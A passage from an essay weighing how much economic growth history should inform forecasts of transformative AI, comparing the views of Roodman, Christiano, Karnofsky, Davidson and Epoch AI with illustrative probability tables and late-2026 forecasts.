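Even a reliable date for explosive growth would not date AI precisely, because new technologies take time to raise output. The White House chapter attributes many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, and one study that Cunningham summarises puts the delay for electricity at about 30 years. If growth became explosive in 2074, the later of the two dates from Roodman's curve, a 20-year delay would mean that capable AI arrived in 2054. AI might shorten the delay by helping firms adopt it, but nobody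 knows by how much.

The delay also means ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. Growth would probably look ordinary until firms were using such AI on a large scale.

### Transformation without explosive growth

The bottleneck example shows how AI could transform the world without explosive growth. In that example, AI does all cognitive work and output rises by less than a fifth, yet every office worker would need a different job. That could easily be as large a change as the Industrial Revolution, but the rise in output, spread over 20 years, would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

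Some of AI's largest effects might barely show up in GDP. Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's essay suggests that AI-assisted medical research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains could matter more than the extra output.

The dangers could come early too. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can cause great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would leave most bottlenecks in place, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology lab. Even a correct date for explosive growth could therefore badly mislead a forecaster mainly interested in such risks.

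### Can a trend date something it doesn't name?

The best reply is that a trend can help predict when something will arrive without showing what it will be. In 1700, someone who believed that growth tended to speed up could have expected it to do so again without knowing about steam engines. Davidson makes a similar point about economists a thousand years ago, who probably couldn't have imagined what would let the modern economy double every 30 years. Not being able to think of a cause would have been a poor reason for them to rule out faster growth.

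This might work because, as Hanson suggests, a larger economy makes more attempts to find new ways of growing. It can also afford more expensive attempts, and AI depends on chip factories and data centres that a much smaller economy couldn't have paid for. If new inputs tend to appear when the economy is large enough to develop them, its size gives a rough idea of when to expect them, and AI may be the next one.

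This reply shows that growth history can be relevant to AI timelines even if the old feedback loop is broken. But any date based on that history is very imprecise. It relies on two past transitions at most, and the economy has doubled more than twice since 1970 without a new input restarting the acceleration. The argument roughly supports the earlier estimate of a 15–30% chance of another jump within two doublings, and that jump could have a cause other than AI.

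## How much weight should an AI forecast give to growth history?

Forecasters who assume that the coming decades will resemble recent ones should give growth history a good deal of weight, because it is a strong reason to drop that assumption. It should now count for very little with forecasters who already take rapid change seriously and follow AI research closely.

AI Impacts was unsure how much weight to give historical trends, and whether to rely on the long acceleration or the recent stagnation. Other forecasters have mostly used growth history for less demanding purposes than predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

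### Christiano's forecasts

In 2017, Christiano came close to using growth history as a timetable. His post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to list how long each doubling of world output has taken since 1 CE. The first took 1,000 years and the second about 600. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, but the next took 20.

Christiano expected the acceleration to resume eventually. In his sketch, a 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and the next four doublings take 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, so by 2043 the economy is doubling in months. He had little idea whether this sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

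He also drew a general rule from the list. In 10,000 BCE, when output doubled about every 4,000 years, someone could have guessed that the Industrial Revolution would come "a few doublings from now". Using that date for almost any ambitious invention would have been accurate to within a few percent. Applied to the present, the rule implies that within 20 to 80 years the economy will be doubling every few years and most ambitious technologies will have arrived.

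His own list allows a rough test of the rule. The Industrial Revolution came about three doubling times after 10,000 BCE and just under two after 1 CE, so the rule works for both dates. But in 1975 output was doubling every 15 years, and growth has not accelerated in the 51 years since, which is more than three doubling times.

A commenter on the post raised a similar objection. By their figures, the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. Apart from rare fluctuations, growth had apparently never before slowed over three doublings, so the fastest growth might already be in the past.

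By 2020, in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano was making a weaker claim. He still thought renewed acceleration was the most likely course, but he didn't think any specific course was very likely. Even this "maybe, maybe not" view was a large change from assuming that the future will be like the recent past. It also led him to mostly dismiss the argument that this century is probably not the most important one because most centuries aren't. He wrote that the main effect of the view was to make him look at what was happening in technology.

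In November, Christiano gave a newer forecast in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. This doesn't strictly contradict his 2017 forecast, because superintelligence is a different event from an economy that doubles every few years. But the range he gave in 2017 didn't begin until 2037, ten years after that one-year period ends.

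### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), used growth history to answer the objection that his forecast was too wild to take seriously. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In his view, people who call such a claim too wild usually have a low starting probability in mind. For example, hardly any startups become the next Google, so a founder who predicts that theirs will needs unusually good evidence.

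Karnofsky therefore looked for starting probabilities that might make his own forecast seem wild. One comes from counting centuries. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, any given century has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one. He argues that the present is unusual in several ways. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

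A forecast can also start from steady growth. The kind of AI Karnofsky had in mind might make the economy grow by 100% a year, and if it were coming soon, growth should already be speeding up. He found this objection reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

Karnofsky replied that the longer record mostly shows acceleration, so the recent lack of it could be a "blip". He dates the lack of acceleration to the past 200 years, though in Roodman's series the growth rate of gross world product kept rising until the 1960s. Roodman's model projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, not far from what Karnofsky's probabilities suggested. Karnofsky offered this as a perspective on the burden of proof, not as his main forecast of when AI will arrive.

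If better data showed no long acceleration, Karnofsky would replace Roodman's extrapolation with Hanson's. He says in his note for Cold Takes that his theoretical case would still hold, because it comes from growth models rather than ancient data, but that he would lose a historical example of the feedback loop.

Hanson's extrapolation isn't useful if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, a possibility the note doesn't discuss. In that case, we could still use history to reject the idea that 3% growth is permanent, but we couldn't conclude from it that another change is likely this century.

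### A little weight on an extreme forecast

Roodman recommends mixing his model with more conventional forecasts. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that also considering an outside view can improve predictions, at least over short periods. Giving his model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast of stagnation would make extreme outcomes more probable.

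Suppose a conventional forecast gives explosive growth by 2059 a 0.1% chance. Roodman's fitted model gives it about 95%. With 95% of the weight on the conventional forecast and 5% on the model, the combined chance is 4.8%, almost 50 times the conventional figure, while the most likely growth rate barely changes.

Nearly all of that 4.8% reflects the weight given to the model. The method turns a judgement about how far to trust an extrapolation into a probability, so the result is only as reliable as that judgement. It can still help someone decide whether to prepare for extreme outcomes, since a 5% chance may justify far more preparation than a 0.1% chance.

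Garfinkel agreed that this reasoning makes sense but said it doesn't change his mind much in practice, because he would be surprised if one simple model described ten thousand years of growth.

### Counting research effort

Davidson's semi-informative priors are an outside view that doesn't rely on economic growth. They estimate when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), based only on how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded.

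Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the method starts from Laplace's rule, used earlier to estimate the chance of another jump in growth. Each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, counts as a failed trial. After 65 failures, the rule gives a 1/67, or 1.5%, chance of success in the next year. But in 1956 it would have given an absurdly high chance of success, 50% in the first year and 91% within ten.

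Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, based on how quickly people have achieved other ambitious goals. His comparisons include technologies that transformed work and famous mathematical conjectures. In the version he mainly uses, the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(1/p + n)

where p is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failures so far. If p is 1/300, the yearly chance falls only to 1/365 after 65 failures. Decades of failure are weak evidence against a technology that nobody should have expected quickly. Adding up the chances from 2021 to 2036 gives about 4%, which matches Davidson's central estimate when each trial is a year.

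His estimate rises if he defines trials by effort instead of time. It is 8% by 2036 if each trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% if each is a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system. Weighting the three definitions equally, he estimated about 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The choice of unit also affects these estimates, though less than it did for jumps in growth.

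Economic history plays only a minor role in the method. When Davidson tries ancient start dates, he gives the ancient years less weight, according to how small the population or economic growth was then.

Karnofsky noted that Davidson's probabilities were only a little lower than his own, so specific evidence about AI didn't have to overcome an enormous burden of proof. Unlike Roodman's curve, that conclusion doesn't depend on whether ancient growth accelerated, so it is a stronger reply to the objection that forecasts of transformative AI are too wild.

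The method's main weakness is that it ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. Epoch AI's 2022 explanation lists this as a reason to think the method's near-term estimates are too high, because systems then were far from AGI. In late 2026, the same omission probably makes the estimates too low.

### How Epoch AI's review rated growth extrapolation

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed the main forecasts of transformative AI or AGI. Eight staff members divided their trust among five quantitative models:

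| Model | What it extrapolates from | Average weight | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Computing needed, judged by brains and evolution | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Research effort so far | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| Erdil's phase transitions | Hanson's growth modes | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a brain | 3% | 25% | 88% |
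| Insights model | Rate of major discoveries in AI | 3% | 8% | 15% |

Epoch AI left out Roodman's model because it doesn't explicitly forecast AI. Growth history therefore received about a sixth of the weight, all of it through the episodic reading. Staff members' individual weights for Erdil's model ranged from 4% to 29%.

Erdil's model made the combined forecast later. The weighted average of the 2050 column is about 29% with his model and 33% without it. Epoch AI's own average is 27%, because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging. His model gives low figures partly because it estimates the chance of a growth jump, and converting that into a chance of AI requires a further assumption about whether AI would cause the jump.

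The effect of growth history on a forecast depends on what the forecaster combines it with. It raised Karnofsky's estimate relative to a forecast of steady growth, but lowered Epoch AI's average relative to a forecast based on computing trends.

Forecasters who gave an overall judgement instead of building a model expected transformative AI much sooner, with a combined estimate of a 57% chance by 2050. One group, Samotsvety, had recently moved its dates earlier, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift from outside views to inside views. Some forecasters were therefore already relying less on long-run patterns before the AI advances of the next three years.

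### A calculation with three readings

The following numbers are illustrative. They combine the three main readings of growth history into one chance that growth will accelerate sharply by 2060:

| Reading | Credence | Chance of acceleration by 2060 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Episodic | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| One-off transition | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | – | 33% |

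Under the hyperbolic reading, transformative AI has a 60% chance rather than nearly 100%, because the trend may not resume. Suppose a sceptic halves the credence in that reading to 20% and gives each rival reading 40%. That is a large concession, but it lowers the overall forecast by only nine percentage points, to 24%.

Next, suppose direct evidence about AI is ten times as likely to appear if an acceleration is coming as if it isn't. Seeing that evidence multiplies the odds of an acceleration by ten. A 33% chance (odds of 0.49 to 1) rises to 83% (4.9 to 1), and the sceptic's 24% rises to 76%. The table also includes a forecaster who accepts only the one-off reading, and a case in which the evidence is a hundred times as likely.

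| Starting point | No direct evidence | Odds multiplied by 10 | Odds multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off reading only | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% hyperbolic, 40% for each rival | 24% | 76% | 97% |
| 40% hyperbolic, 30% for each rival | 33% | 83% | 98% |

The two forecasters who mix the readings differ by a factor of 1.6 in their odds, which is much smaller than a factor of ten. Their disagreement about ancient populations matters little once they have good evidence about AI.

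But the forecaster who accepts only the one-off reading needs the tenfold evidence to reach 34%, about where the most optimistic forecaster started. In this example, taking growth history seriously raises the forecast almost as much as the direct evidence does. The exact credences matter much less than whether a forecaster gives any real weight to renewed acceleration.

### Where the calculation fails

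Multiplying the total odds by ten also changes the credences. Acceleration was most likely under the hyperbolic reading, so evidence of a coming acceleration supports that reading. In the first mixture, its credence rises from 40% to 64%, which means that news from an AI company would greatly raise the probability that growth was already accelerating in 3000 BCE.

This is partly justified, since a hypothesis becomes more credible when something it predicted starts to happen. But recent AI progress came from better chips, algorithms and investment, and we might have seen the same progress under any of the readings. In that case, the credences should stay the same and the tenfold factor should apply within each reading. The chances of acceleration then become 94%, 77% and 34%, and the total is 71% instead of 83%. The sceptic's total is 63% instead of 76%.

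Strong direct evidence can also make the readings of growth history irrelevant. A forecaster who could measure exactly how close AI was to automating research would not need ancient growth rates to predict when that would happen. Even imperfect measurements reduce what history can add, because they already contain much of the information about AI that history could provide.

Another problem is that acceleration and the arrival of AI are different events. Suppose AI would cause three quarters of accelerations, and would also arrive by 2060 in 30% of the futures without one. The chance of AI by 2060, before any direct evidence, is then about

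0.33 × 0.75 + 0.67 × 0.30 ≈ 45%

For the sceptic, the same calculation gives 41%. The disagreement about history, worth nine points for growth, is worth only four for AI.

The tenfold factor is also a guess, and it should probably differ between the two events. Evidence that AI can do research bears directly on whether powerful AI will arrive. It is weaker evidence that world output will accelerate, because bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy could prevent that.

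### The direct evidence of late 2026

The most influential new evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They reported on 5 November that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that AI caused most of the speed-up.

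METR's estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed the most important evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

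The report is relevant to the growth argument because it describes a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. Growth history can only suggest that such a loop might return to the economy. METR tried to measure one in operation, but only within one company's research.

The data also raise the familiar question of whether a few points show a jump or a continuous acceleration. According to the commentary, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. When unreleased models are included, acceleration describes the data better.

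### Do current forecasts still use growth history?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

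None of their methods uses growth history. They extrapolate the quality of AI's research judgement, how much staff think AI speeds up their work, and the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated. They also use Davidson's simple model and a larger one of their own, filtered to match METR's estimates. The dates for the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

These forecasts change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time*. That commentary puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and expresses concern that some people are overreacting.

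In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively over the next three years with a fixed stock of computing. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gives it more than 50%. Erdil wrote the growth-mode forecast that Epoch AI reviewed, but the disagreement he describes here is about how far better software alone can speed up AI research.

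The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, before METR's report. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

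The experts also gave AI a 35% chance of having at least as much impact as agriculture by 2040. Their AGI forecast implies about a 20% chance by 2039, which suggests that many of them think AI could transform the world before it meets the survey's definition of AGI.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
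| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three by November 2027, without a slowdown |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as the panel judges it | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |

Growth history doesn't appear in the reasons these forecasters give. The survey didn't ask its panelists how they reached their probabilities, though, so some of them may still use it.

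Some forecasters still use an outside view, but theirs leaves room for late dates, whereas Karnofsky's made early dates easier to believe. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly to allow for the view that AI will turn out to be a normal technology and partly from a general sense that dramatic predictions tend to fail.

### A starting point that evidence can overwhelm

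The best argument for still using growth history is that people with similar information about AI make forecasts that differ by decades. Part of the gap between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2050 probably comes from different views of how unusual rapid change would be, and growth history is evidence on that question. A reader who can't judge METR's report because its key evidence is missing can still learn from growth history that growth rates have changed enormously.

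Growth history is much less useful for forecasting the next few years. Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 averages about 0.5% a year. The earlier estimate of a 15–30% chance of another growth jump within two doublings, or about 47 years, also averages less than 1% a year. Raising 0.5% to an even chance of AGI in 2027 would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 200. So someone taking an outside view can defend the possibility of transformative AI this century and still require very strong evidence for a forecast that it will arrive next year.

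Davidson's estimate includes none of the evidence about AI since 2020. That evidence may be strong enough for forecasters to safely ignore a disagreement about growth history that changes the odds by a factor of 1.6. This is the main reason to call growth history nearly redundant.

AI's effect will also appear late in growth figures. In the 2020 discussion, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add ten. Before then it would be too small to stand out in world output, though it would be obvious to anyone studying AI directly.

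The case for treating growth history as redundant is stronger for forecasts of the next few years than for forecasts of the century, where it is more useful as a prior. In both cases, a forecast should start from growth history and then be updated on newer evidence. Averaging the growth-based forecast with newer ones, as Epoch AI's review did, dilutes models based on measured AI progress with one that leaves it out. As a starting point, growth history can make transformative AI plausible without preventing the forecast from changing when better evidence arrives.
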